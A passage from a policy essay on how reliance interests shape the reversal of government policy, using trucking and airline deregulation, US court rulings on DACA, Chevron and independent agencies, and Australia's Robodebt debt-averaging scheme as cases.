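This reduced the value of a licence before Congress voted. In the example above, the buyer paid $500,000 because the extra $50,000 a year seemed permanent. A buyer who expected it to last only three more years would pay about $124,000. Adaptive expectations had helped to build the constituency, but they could also weaken it. The ICC's new policy also made blocking a bill in Congress less useful, because the commission could keep issuing licences under the old law. Not everyone foresaw that licences would lose value. In June 1979 Roadway,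 a large trucking firm, applied to buy another company's rights in Tennessee for $600,000.

By late 1979 the industry and many members of Congress feared that the ICC was exceeding its powers. Senator Howard Cannon, who chaired the committee responsible for trucking, told the commissioners that Congress "was mad as hell", according to a Cato Institute article. Cannon promised them a bill by June 1980 if they held off on further deregulation. The resulting Motor Carrier Act was more modest than Carter and Kennedy had wanted. Mabley and Strack point out in *Deregulation* that the ICC could still restrict entry and regulate prices.

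The most important change was to the burden of proof. Existing truckers now had to show that a new service would be inconsistent with the public's needs, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Motor Carrier Act*. In the ten months or so after the Act, the ICC granted 16,033 applications from common carriers (firms that serve the general public) and refused 94. Congress abolished the commission at the end of 1995, fifteen years after the end of the restriction that had made licences valuable.

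### Rival explanations

McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, contrasts Derthick and Quirk's account with the economic theory of regulation, which explains deregulation by the interests of the groups involved. In this view, a regulation becomes vulnerable when its beneficiaries no longer gain enough from it to defend it. That fits the airlines, which had wasted much of their extra profit on flying half-empty planes, but it fits trucking badly, because firms were still paying millions for licences in the late 1970s.

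Levine, who had joined the CAB's staff under Kahn, suggests in *Revisionism Revised?* that bad regulation may sometimes be a mistake that democratic politics can correct, rather than the inevitable result of pressure from organised groups. This explains how reform was possible, but not why a mistake that Keyes had described in 1949 lasted until 1978. *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation* (2020) traces part of the political support for deregulation to distrust of bureaucracy among the New Left and the 1960s counterculture. If so, it is less surprising that Democrats led a campaign to free markets from regulation.

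These explanations are compatible, and Derthick and Quirk's explains trucking best. But it depends on several things happening at once: inflation, a body of research, an ambitious senator and regulators willing to give up their own powers. The airline and trucking laws are also not independent tests of it, since many of the same politicians passed both and the trucking reformers could point to the airline reformers' success.

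### What the losers received

Congress expected the Motor Carrier Act to destroy the value of licences. A House report on the bill said lawmakers should consider relief as early as possible if this happened. Wilson Freight had paid $2.45 million in 1976 for the right to carry goods between Atlanta and Cincinnati. When Wilson failed in 1980, it could not sell its licences for any significant sum, and a competitor got temporary permission to serve the same route simply by applying.

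In December 1980 the body that sets American accounting standards told trucking firms to write off the entire remaining cost of their licences at once, and the ICC adopted the same rule. One company's assets fell from $46 million to $28 million because $18 million of them were licences. A write-off takes no cash from a business, but it can reduce how much it can borrow. McNair Transport, a Texas firm that hauled petroleum, had been negotiating a $3 million loan to buy trucks. Its bank would lend up to three times the firm's equity (its assets minus its debts). Once the bank stopped counting the licences, the firm's equity fell from $1.09 million to $337,000, and its loan limit fell from $3.3 million to $1 million.

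Existing tax law offered the truckers little help. When the state of Washington opened its trucking market in the 1930s, a federal court refused to let a licence holder deduct the loss. The court reasoned that the firm could still use its licence and that nobody can own a right to have a law stay the same. Leech's *Motor Carrier Act of 1980* reviewed this case law and recommended a way to compensate the truckers. Senator Bob Packwood, a sponsor of the 1980 Act, told the Senate Finance Committee hearing that "we have taken away a property right without compensation".

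Congress gave trucking firms a tax deduction for their licences. The bill considered at the hearing would have spread the deduction over three years, with a minimum of $50,000 for each firm, at an estimated cost to the Treasury of $529 million over four years. The law Congress passed in August 1981 was less generous. It let a firm deduct its licence's remaining tax value, usually the price it had paid, in equal monthly instalments over five years (Code of Federal Regulations, 2004).

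The buyer in the earlier example could therefore deduct $100,000 a year. At the top corporate tax rate of the time, 46 per cent, this would save at most $46,000 a year, or $230,000 of the $500,000 loss over five years. A firm without taxable profits would save nothing straight away. Holders who had received their licences free in 1935 could deduct almost nothing, and those who had bought cheaply got no relief for the later rise in price. Rentar's licences had a book value of $2.8 million and an appraised value of $26 million, but it expected a refund of only $355,632 even under the more generous bill.

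Some firms tried to claim the whole loss at once. CRST, a trucking company, deducted $3.66 million, saying it had abandoned its old licences in 1980. The tax authority refused the claim, partly because CRST had kept using some of the old licences while it waited for new ones. The company was still disputing the decision before the Eighth Circuit in 1990 (*Crst, Inc., Appellant, v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue, Appellee*, 1990).

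The deduction went to the companies and gave drivers nothing, although limits on entry had raised drivers' pay too. The economist Nancy Rose estimated in 1987 that unionised truckers had earned about 50 per cent more than non-union ones under regulation, and less than 30 per cent more afterwards. She also calculated that workers had received at least two-thirds of the industry's extra income from regulation. Michael Belzer later found that drivers' real earnings fell by roughly 30 per cent between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. Deregulation let non-union firms enter the market and undercut the others, but it cannot account for the whole fall, because unions were losing members across the economy and a deep recession began in 1981.

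Airline workers did little better. The 1978 Act promised payments to long-serving employees who lost their jobs because of deregulation, but Congress never provided the money. Deregulation created a new entrenched arrangement, a subsidy called Essential Air Service for small towns that feared losing their flights. Congress meant it to ease the transition for ten years, but extended it and finally made it permanent.

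### How airline deregulation became hard to reverse

Opponents of a reform can try to reverse it after it passes. In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik compares reforms that lasted with others that later governments reversed or eroded. He finds that the lasting ones, including airline deregulation, broke up the old network of agencies, firms and politicians around a policy and gave new groups reasons to defend the change.

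The closure of the CAB left the airlines with no agency to lobby for protection. Several airlines that had grown up under regulation also disappeared. Braniff stopped flying in 1982, and Eastern and Pan Am followed in 1991. The survivors rebuilt their businesses around the freedom to choose routes, and many adopted hub-and-spoke networks, in which passengers change planes at a central airport. Direct flights between every pair of ten cities require 45 routes, but a hub in one of the cities reduces that to nine. Airlines bought aircraft, leased terminals and planned timetables to suit these networks.

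A new board that assigned routes and fares would make many of those investments less valuable. It would also have to decide which cities lost flights and which airlines gave up profitable routes. The networks created by deregulation depended on open entry, just as assets created under regulation had depended on limits to entry. The reform had increasing returns because each hub an airline built made it more expensive to restore the old system.

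The lack of a serious attempt to restore the CAB is weaker evidence, because people may prefer the present system. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, find "little reason to second-guess airline deregulation", despite volatile profits and worries about dominant airlines. But Sitaraman (2025), testifying to the Senate, urged Congress to consider significant reforms and new rules to promote competition and resilience. The Reason Foundation's *Re-regulating airlines won’t help air travelers* disputes the claim that deregulation concentrated flights at large hubs at the expense of smaller communities.

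The four largest airlines now have about three-quarters of domestic capacity, and Spirit, a low-cost competitor, has collapsed. Stout told a House committee in 2026 that government constraints limit competition more than airlines do, but also lists hub dominance and frequent-flyer programmes among the established carriers' advantages. The networks that make deregulation hard to reverse also make it harder for new airlines to compete.

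## How courts weigh reliance: DACA, Chevron deference and independent agencies

Congress did not have to give trucking firms tax relief for their worthless licences. American courts seldom protect people who relied on a law that the legislature later repeals. They give more protection to people who relied on a government agency's policy. If the agency reverses the policy without considering their reliance interests, they can ask a court to set the reversal aside. The agency may then try again with better reasons, so the law delays the reversal but does not forbid it.

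### What an agency must explain

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court explained how this applies to changes of policy. The Federal Communications Commission had begun to treat a single swear word on air as a possible offence, after years of tolerating isolated ones, and the Court accepted the change. An agency must show that it knows it is changing policy and has good reasons, but it need not convince a court that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a fuller explanation if people rely heavily on the old policy.

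In *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a Department of Labor rule because the department had not adequately explained its change of position. Federal law requires overtime pay after 40 hours a week but exempts salesmen, parts staff and mechanics at car dealerships. In 1970 the department said the exemption did not cover service advisors, who sell repairs to customers. Courts disagreed, and in 1978 the department told dealers that service advisors could be exempt. Dealers and advisors negotiated pay on that basis for more than thirty years. In 2011 the department returned to its 1970 position, saying little more than that it thought its reading of the law was reasonable.

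Service advisors at a Mercedes-Benz dealership near Los Angeles then sued for overtime. The Court ruled that after "decades of industry reliance" the department owed a fuller explanation, and that judges should give its new regulation no special weight. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that the department might still have adequate reasons for its view. Two years later the Court interpreted the statute for itself and ruled 5–4 that the advisors were exempt. The dealers' reliance affected how much the department had to explain, but it did not determine who was entitled to overtime.

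### Ending protection for 700,000 people

In 2012 Barack Obama's administration created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) for people who had come to the United States as children and had no legal right to stay. The Department of Homeland Security promised to defer their deportation for two years at a time and let them apply for permission to work. About 700,000 people enrolled.

In September 2017, Donald Trump's attorney general advised that DACA was unlawful. Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, ended it the next day. Recipients whose protection would expire within six months could renew it once, and the rest would lose theirs when it expired. Several groups sued, and lower courts kept renewals available while the litigation continued.

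In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside Duke's decision by five votes to four. Everyone involved agreed that the department could end DACA, but they disputed how it had done so. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the attorney general's legal objection concerned benefits such as work permits, so Duke should have considered withdrawing those while continuing to protect people from deportation. He also faulted her for ignoring reliance, but because the first fault was enough to set the decision aside, the case does not show whether ignoring reliance would have been enough by itself.

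Recipients told the Court that they had relied on DACA to start degrees, careers and businesses, buy homes and have children. They also estimated that excluding them from lawful work could cost the economy $215 billion over ten years. The government replied that nobody could rely on a programme that expressly conferred no rights and lasted two years at a time. Roberts accepted that these terms might weaken a reliance claim, but said that the department had to make that judgement itself. It could have considered letting people finish a degree, military service or a course of medical treatment. After considering recipients' reliance, it could still have decided that other concerns mattered more.

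This duty could easily become a formality. In June 2018 Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote that the reliance interests did not outweigh DACA's doubtful legality and her other reasons for ending it. The majority disregarded most of her memo because she had defended Duke's decision instead of making a new one. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought her explanation was sufficient. The majority did not say whether a similar passage would have been enough in a new decision.

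The ruling also left open whether DACA was lawful. The administration could have started again, but it had only seven months left in office. It stopped accepting new applicants and shortened renewals to one year, but did not complete a second attempt to end the programme before Joe Biden became president and ordered the department to preserve it. Justice Samuel Alito, quoted in the Center for Immigration Studies' *SCOTUS Strikes Down DACA Rescission*, complained that the courts had blocked the change "during an entire Presidential term". Writing a better memo would have taken the government very little effort, but the delay mattered much more because it pushed the decision past an election.

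A larger programme was easier to end. In 2014 the Obama administration planned to offer protection similar to DACA's to up to 4.3 million parents of citizens and permanent residents, but a court blocked the plan before it began. According to the Supreme Court's record of the DACA case, the Department of Homeland Security cited the continuing lawsuit as one of its reasons for cancelling the plan in June 2017. Since nobody had yet received protection under the plan, there were no recipients who had come to rely on it.

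Neither DACA recipients nor most of the European citizens whose lives in Britain depended on its EU membership could vote, but only the DACA recipients could challenge the reversal they faced in court. However, the duty to consider reliance binds agencies and not Congress, which could have ended DACA by passing a law.

### Taking interpretation back from the agencies

Courts had also delegated some of their own work to agencies. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they preferred another reading. According to the Cato Institute, more than 18,000 federal court opinions had cited *Chevron* by the time the Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

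Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They must still respect a statute that gives an agency discretion, as long as the agency stays within its limits and the Constitution allows the delegation (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2024).

Roberts, writing for the six conservative justices, denied that *Chevron* had created much reliance worth protecting. He argued, in the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, that the doctrine destroyed reliance by letting agencies switch between reasonable readings of a statute. The car dealers' history supports him. The Department of Labor changed its position in 1978 and again in 2011, and an appeals court deferred to its latest view before the Supreme Court intervened. The Supreme Court had stopped deferring to agencies under *Chevron* after 2016, so nobody could be sure it would apply the doctrine in a new case.

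Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that *Chevron* had become "part of the warp and woof of modern government" (Liptak, 2024). For forty years, Congress had written statutes expecting agencies to fill gaps in them, and agencies and businesses had planned on the same basis.

The two justices were describing different kinds of reliance: a dealer's on the rules about whether it owes overtime, and Congress's on the rule about who would settle questions it had left open. *Chevron* made the overtime rules less stable, but the rule Congress relied on had been fairly steady since 1984.

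The majority protected reliance on particular rules by leaving earlier rulings in force. If a court had upheld a regulation under *Chevron*, its ruling remains a precedent, and the court's use of *Chevron* is not enough reason to overturn it. Roberts relied on a long-standing principle that courts should be especially slow to abandon their interpretations of statutes, since Congress can amend the statute. Kagan doubted that the assurance would last, because judges who want to discard an old ruling can usually find a special reason. The assurance still made the change much less disruptive, since without it businesses could have faced new disputes over thousands of settled rules at once.

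### Independent agencies after *Slaughter*

Congress had a stronger claim to reliance in the case on independent agencies. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could bar the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Congress then created many more agencies whose members had similar protection. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members without alleging any of these faults, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

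In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump on 29 June 2026 and overruled the 1935 decision. Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on that decision when it designed independent agencies. Roberts answered that this was "precisely the problem". He compared Congress to someone claiming land by "adverse possession", the rule that a person who openly occupies another's land for long enough may come to own it. He thought Congress could not acquire part of the president's power that way, and that the public's reliance on accountable government mattered more, because voters need to know whom to blame when officials use power badly.

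Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that this reasoning defeats the purpose of following precedent, which is partly to protect people who trusted a decision that later judges think wrong. She showed that Congress had deliberately relied on the 1935 ruling. Within weeks, the House of Representatives amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to give its members the same protection. She added that firms and ordinary people had made plans assuming that some decisions would not depend only on party advantage.

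Roberts's comparison has some force, since a branch of government should not gain a constitutional power merely by exercising it for a long time. But the comparison leaves out that Congress had also given power away, to commissions it believed no president could fully control. The president has now gained control of that power without a new vote in Congress.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, called the consequence "a ratchet effect". Leaving aside the Senate's rules on ending debate, 218 representatives and 51 senators can pass a law that delegates a power if every member votes. If the president vetoes a bill to take the power back, Congress needs 290 representatives and 67 senators to override the veto. A president who wants to keep the power therefore needs the support of only 34 senators. Roberts himself had stressed this difficulty earlier in 2026, in a case about Trump's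 tariffs.

Congress once had an easier method, the legislative veto. Over about fifty years it passed nearly 300 of these provisions, many of which let a single chamber cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. The Court struck them down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Roberts cited that case in *Slaughter* to show that a practice does not become constitutional by being common. The two rulings have made it harder for Congress to control powers it has delegated.

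The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists some options that Congress still has. It could abolish an agency, take back some of the agency's powers, or bar the agency from acting without votes from commissioners of both parties. The president could veto any such law. The Senate doesn't need the president's agreement to refuse to confirm nominees, but refusing may leave an agency with too few members to work.

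On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled 5–4 that governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, keep their protection from dismissal. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026), Roberts based his reasoning on the founders' belief that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference", so the official reason was history, not reliance. But Kavanaugh warned that uncertainty about the bank's independence could destabilise the economy. Investors would probably react within hours to a threat to the Federal Reserve, whereas the harm from a more partisan FTC might take years to appear and be hard to trace.

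### When settled expectations deserve protection

These cases leave open when people who relied on an old policy should be protected from losses if it changes. The best-known economic answer is that they should usually bear those losses themselves. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about what government will do is in many ways like any other uncertainty. A shop owner considers the risk that fashions will change when deciding how much to spend. If the government promises to cover losses from a change in the law, investors have no reason to consider the risk of such a change and will invest too much in arrangements that may end.

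Suppose a clinic can spend 100 on equipment that is fully useful only under one government programme. The equipment will produce benefits worth 130 if the programme continues and 20 if the government ends it. The programme has a 30 per cent chance of ending. Suppose also that the clinic's benefits equal society's. These figures are invented.

| | Programme continues (70%) | Programme ends (30%) | Expected return to the clinic |
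|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 130 | 20 | 97 |
| Compensation of 80 | 130 | 100 | 121 |

Without compensation, the clinic expects to lose 3 and does not buy the equipment. If the government promises to pay it 80 should the programme end, the clinic expects to gain 21 and buys it. The expected loss to society is still 3, because the compensation only moves money from taxpayers to the clinic. The promise also makes the programme harder to end, since the government would then owe 80 to every clinic that bought the equipment.

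But compensation can also make reform easier by persuading people to give up an arrangement they would otherwise fight to keep, which is one way out of Tullock's transitional gains trap. Which effect it has depends largely on what people expect. Investors will come to count on compensation if the government pays it every time, but a payment they did not expect cannot have influenced their earlier investments.

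One can reply on grounds of fairness that losses from a change in the law differ from losses from a change in fashion, because the government decides whether they happen and has often encouraged people to expose themselves to them. DACA applicants, for example, had to identify themselves to the department that could deport them. A reform may also benefit millions of people while a few bear nearly all the losses. Shareholders can limit their risk by spreading their money over many companies, but a student has only one career and cannot buy insurance against deportation. It is also hard to see who would have gained if DACA recipients had studied less in case the programme ended.

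English courts have sometimes made public bodies keep promises that people relied on. In 1993 a health authority persuaded Pamela Coughlan and several other severely disabled patients to move to a new home, which it promised would be theirs for life. It later decided to close the home to save money. In 1999 the Court of Appeal ruled that breaking the promise would be so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power. The authority had made a specific promise to a few people, and keeping it would mainly cost money. People who apply to a national programme after being told it may end have a much weaker claim, though DACA shows that they may still have one.

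Kaplow's argument is therefore most convincing for firms that knew the risk and could spread it. The case for protection is strongest when a government encouraged people to rely on a policy and they had no good way to limit their losses.

### Exemptions, notice and popular control

Governments usually have options between full compensation and none. Kaplow (2003) compares a range of policies: compensation, exemptions for existing investments, delayed or partial change, immediate change, and retroactive change.

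In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Shavell (2008) argues for exemptions on grounds other than fairness, because a new rule often brings smaller benefits where people already comply with the old one. Suppose a new filter costs a factory 10 million and prevents pollution that would do 12 million of harm. Every new factory should install it, for a net gain of 2 million. But suppose an older factory already has a filter that prevents 9 million of that harm. Replacing it would cost 10 million and prevent only another 3 million of harm, so society is better off if the older factory is exempt. Sunk costs play no part in this argument, because the old filter still prevents harm. The exemption should end when the old filter wears out, but owners may keep ageing factories open to preserve the exemption.

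Advance notice reduces the losses from ending a programme. Suppose a clinic buys equipment for 100 and it loses 10 in value each year. Ending the programme after two years destroys the remaining 80. If the government instead announces the end at that point but delays it for four years, the loss is 40. Clinics will also stop buying equipment that lasts much longer than the programme, so dependence shrinks during the delay. But the public must wait four years for the benefits of reform, and a new government may cancel the reform before it takes effect. Phasing in a change spreads the losses in a similar way, but each stage gives opponents another chance to stop it.

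Delay of this kind can bring reliance into conflict with popular control. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in the Supreme Court's DACA case, objected that Obama's administration had created the programme through a three-page memo, without a vote in Congress. He thought it perverse that a later administration should need better reasons to end it, and warned that presidents near the end of their terms could use such memos to bind their successors. Reliance also favours people who have already adapted to a policy over those who would gain from changing it. The car dealers could show a court decades of pay agreements, while advisors who had never received overtime had no comparable investment.

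Thomas is right about the incentive, but voters can also lose if the law gives reliance no weight. A government may want people to train for a profession, build a clinic or register with the authorities. Fewer will do so if they expect the next government to drop the policy without considering how they had relied on it, so a majority may be unable to carry out what it voted for.

A duty to consider reliance is a reasonable compromise, because it requires officials to find out whom they would harm but leaves them free to act. Its main drawback is delay, which courts could reduce by deciding such cases faster. Courts could also give less weight to commitments people made after a government had clearly announced that it might end the policy. Otherwise, a programme's supporters could strengthen its legal position by enrolling as many people as possible during the dispute.

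## Robodebt: an automated decision system that was withdrawn

Courts weigh the reliance of people and firms outside the executive. A government can also come to rely on its own policy, especially once it has counted the money it expects the policy to bring in. This happened in Australia with Robodebt, the popular name for a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed money to the welfare system.

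The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme began, why it lasted and what it cost. Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. Human Services paid benefits and recovered debts, and Social Services oversaw the underlying law and policy.

### How the system calculated a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what each employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. Compliance officers at Human Services used to investigate about 20,000 mismatches between tax and income support records for each year. They examined the file, spoke to the person and could demand information from the employer.

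Under Robodebt, the department set out to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years with as little work by its own staff as possible. Extracts from the commission's report, collected in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, describe the procedure:

1. The department compared the income that an employer had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had reported at the time.
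2. If the figures differed, it told the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply or could not explain it, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
4. Wherever this average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system recorded a debt, to which it could add a 10 per cent penalty.

Staff did part of the process by hand until the online system opened in July 2016. The calculation was ordinary arithmetic, not AI, but it replaced an officer's judgement about whether the department had overpaid someone.

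Suppose a woman has no work from July to December and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. In January she finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, reports it and stops claiming. By the end of June she has earned $26,000, and her employer records it as earned over the whole year. The figures and the benefit rule are invented and simpler than the real ones.

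| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | Nothing | $2,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | Nothing |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | $500 | Nothing |
| Overpayment according to the system | $450 | None |

The woman received exactly what she was entitled to. But the system calculates her benefit as if she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight, which would have reduced it to $50. It therefore bills her $450 for each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, or $5,850 in total. With the penalty, she owes $6,435. To get rid of the debt, she must prove what she earned in each fortnight, up to five years later.

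Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular incomes. Before 2015, officers used it fairly rarely, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that their income was regular. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, pointed out on the website Austaxpolicy that the method works especially badly for students because the academic and tax years begin at different times.

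### Savings that the budget had already counted

Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. It was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio for that year's budget, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reports that the government expected the package that included it to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

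The government extended the scheme to further years in late 2015 and again in December 2016. By then it had made some of the new measures part of its election programme, and their savings contributed significantly to its plan for a balanced budget. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports that budgets from 2014–15 to 2021–22 included expected savings of $4.772 billion, but that the scheme delivered an estimated $406 million, less than 9 per cent of that, and cost $971 million to set up, run and wind back.

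A mismatch does not prove an overpayment, but the forecast was based on the idea that hundreds of thousands of mismatches must point to debts worth recovering. The roughly 20,000 files that officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

A revenue forecast can make a policy hard to cancel even when the forecast is wrong. Suppose a budget counts on $100 million from a scheme next year, but the scheme will bring in only $9 million. Cancelling it would reduce actual revenue by $9 million but leave a $100 million gap in the budget. A minister who has promised a balanced budget would have to fill that gap with spending cuts or taxes, and defend them. If the minister keeps the scheme, the $91 million shortfall will emerge gradually and look like a forecasting error.

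The welfare departments and their ministers had promised these savings, so they had a reason to keep the scheme. The finance ministry shared their interest in the budget total, but the pressure the commission documented came mainly from the welfare portfolio. The commission found that, because of the focus on savings, "it was never an option to stop". It recommended that welfare agencies give the finance ministry the assumptions and data behind such forecasts, so that somebody tests them before a budget depends on them.

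This kind of dependence can exist from the start. The Australian budget relied on Robodebt before the system had examined a single case, whereas Medicare Advantage took years to gain enough members to worry Congress.

Human Services still had people to answer calls and review cases, so it could have stopped averaging without first rebuilding its workforce, unlike the invented county, which became dependent when it lost its own claims staff. The forecast savings required the department to remove people from the process, but so many recipients needed help that it had to bring in large numbers of workers on short contracts. From 2018 it also used labour-hire companies, because the government did not want to enlarge the permanent public service.

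### Why the warnings failed

Officials had evidence against the scheme before it began, and more reached them nearly every year.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not comply with the law | Human Services removed references to averaging from the proposal |
| 2014 | In a test, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from debts calculated by hand | Human Services continued to develop the scheme |
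| 2015 | About 60 per cent of people in a pilot did not respond to the department | A manager stopped a written briefing to the department's head |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging alone was not enough evidence of a debt | The department neither appealed nor changed its method |
| 2017 | The consultancy PwC drafted a report on the scheme's deficiencies | The department never took delivery of it |
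| August 2018 | A law firm sent draft advice on whether averaging was lawful | Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised |

From the pilot result, the department could expect around 60 per cent of its full-scale reviews to produce debts that were probably wrong, because it would average the income of people who did not respond.

The best opportunity to stop came in early 2017. By Christmas 2016, Human Services was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal journal LSJ, and newspapers were reporting many complaints. Human Services paused the online system in January, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman. When it handed the advice over, it falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address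 the lawyers' concerns. The system resumed after the Ombudsman concluded in April that it complied with the law.

The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, changed the process so that a member of staff had to take a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. But this did not restore the old investigation, and averaging was still used in between 52 and 66 per cent of the debts between 2017–18 and 2019–20.

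No large group of voters or firms depended on Robodebt, whereas insurers and their members depend on Medicare Advantage. The number of people it harmed also made a quick defeat more likely, but self-undermining feedback built up slowly. Each person received a private letter about a private debt, while ministers spoke publicly of cracking down on welfare cheats, and many felt like criminals. When some complained to journalists, the minister's side used the media to single them out. Anyone could appeal to a tribunal, but one person's success did little to help others because the tribunal did not routinely publish such decisions. The scheme did great harm in the meantime. The mothers of two young men caught up in it told the commission about their sons' suicides, and the commission was confident that there had been other such deaths.

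Meanwhile, admitting the mistake became more expensive. If the government had stopped in January 2017, it would have had to refund about 18 months of unlawful debts, but by November 2019 it faced refunding more than four years of them. The government owed this money whether or not it admitted the mistake. But ministers had to find the money only once they admitted that the debts were unlawful, so delay still helped them in the short term.

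Officials faced a similar problem in their own careers. In 2018 Renée Leon, the new head of Human Services, asked the department's chief counsel more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and the lawyer assured her that it was. The commission thought a frank answer would have raised the question of why the lawyer had not given it a year earlier. Officials who had defended averaging in 2017 therefore had more reason to defend it in 2018. This resembles increasing returns, except that each defence made the next one more attractive only to the people who might otherwise be blamed.

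The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including both the chief counsel and Leon's predecessor, as well as Scott Morrison, the minister who had taken the proposal to Cabinet.

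Factors other than reliance on the budget forecast could also explain these four years. Ministers wanted to look tough on welfare, and their officials were afraid to bring them bad news. Both would have helped sustain the scheme even if it had never appeared in a budget. The commission did conclude that Leon's predecessor kept silent about the misleading Cabinet proposal knowing that the promised savings were impossible without averaging, which supports the budget explanation. But the ministers who needed the savings also wanted to look tough, so this case cannot show how much each motive contributed.

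### How the scheme ended

The scheme began to collapse when recipients took it to court. In February 2019 a woman named Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Five days later, Human Services recalculated it. The commission found that the department was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. The department used the same approach when a second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June.

The lawsuits forced the department to seek legal advice that it could not easily ignore. In March, draft advice from government solicitors said that Masterton had good prospects of winning and recommended that the department ask a senior barrister, possibly the Solicitor-General, about the whole scheme. The department took five months to prepare the request. On 24 September, the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law.

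Leon did not tell the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, until 29 October, and Social Services received the opinion in November. On 19 November Robert announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaged income. A class action began the same day. The government closed the scheme altogether on 30 June 2020. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for it that month.

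After almost three years of public criticism, the announcement came only eight weeks after the Solicitor-General's opinion. This speed suggests the practical obstacles to withdrawal were small. No outside firm had to rebuild its business, and recipients lost no service when averaging stopped. The main obstacles were political and personal, and they no longer prevented withdrawal once a court was likely to decide the question anyway.

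The government still wanted savings after it withdrew the system. Leon recalled that Robert promised to "double down" when she suggested an apology. The commission accepted that he had probably used those words, and took them to mean that the government would look for other ways to recover debts.

### Refunds and compensation

Estimates of the number of victims depend on who is included. *Accountability and justice*, a report calling for the royal commission, estimated that the government had raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia later referred to more than 500,000 victims. The government eventually refunded $746 million and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

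Refunds did not compensate people for the harm the demands had caused. In November 2020, on the day the class action was due to go to trial, the government agreed to pay a further $112 million. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* calculates that more than half of the recipients got less than $300 and a quarter got less than $50.

The royal commission then uncovered evidence that the first settlement had not taken into account. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement, of $548.5 million, the largest in an Australian class action. It includes $475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of $3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September Parliament passed a bill covering these payments, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action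 (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records. The bill exempts them from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, so the compensation will not reduce anyone's welfare payments.

SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. This measures something different from the commission's figure of $971 million, which covered setting up, running and winding back the scheme. The Australian compensation went to people who had lost money while the scheme was running, whereas Congress gave truckers a tax deduction because they lost money when an arrangement ended.

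### Other systems that governments cancelled

Robodebt is one of 61 automated systems on a list compiled by the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University. For *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for systems that governments in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused or cancelled. They asked researchers and campaigners for examples, and searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. They did most of this work in 2020. They then studied 12 cases in detail, including Robodebt.

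Of the 61 systems, 33 were in North America. Policing and justice accounted for 32, and welfare fraud detection for 12. Most cancellations had several causes, so the numbers below add up to more than 61.

| Factor in the decision | Number of systems |
|---|---|
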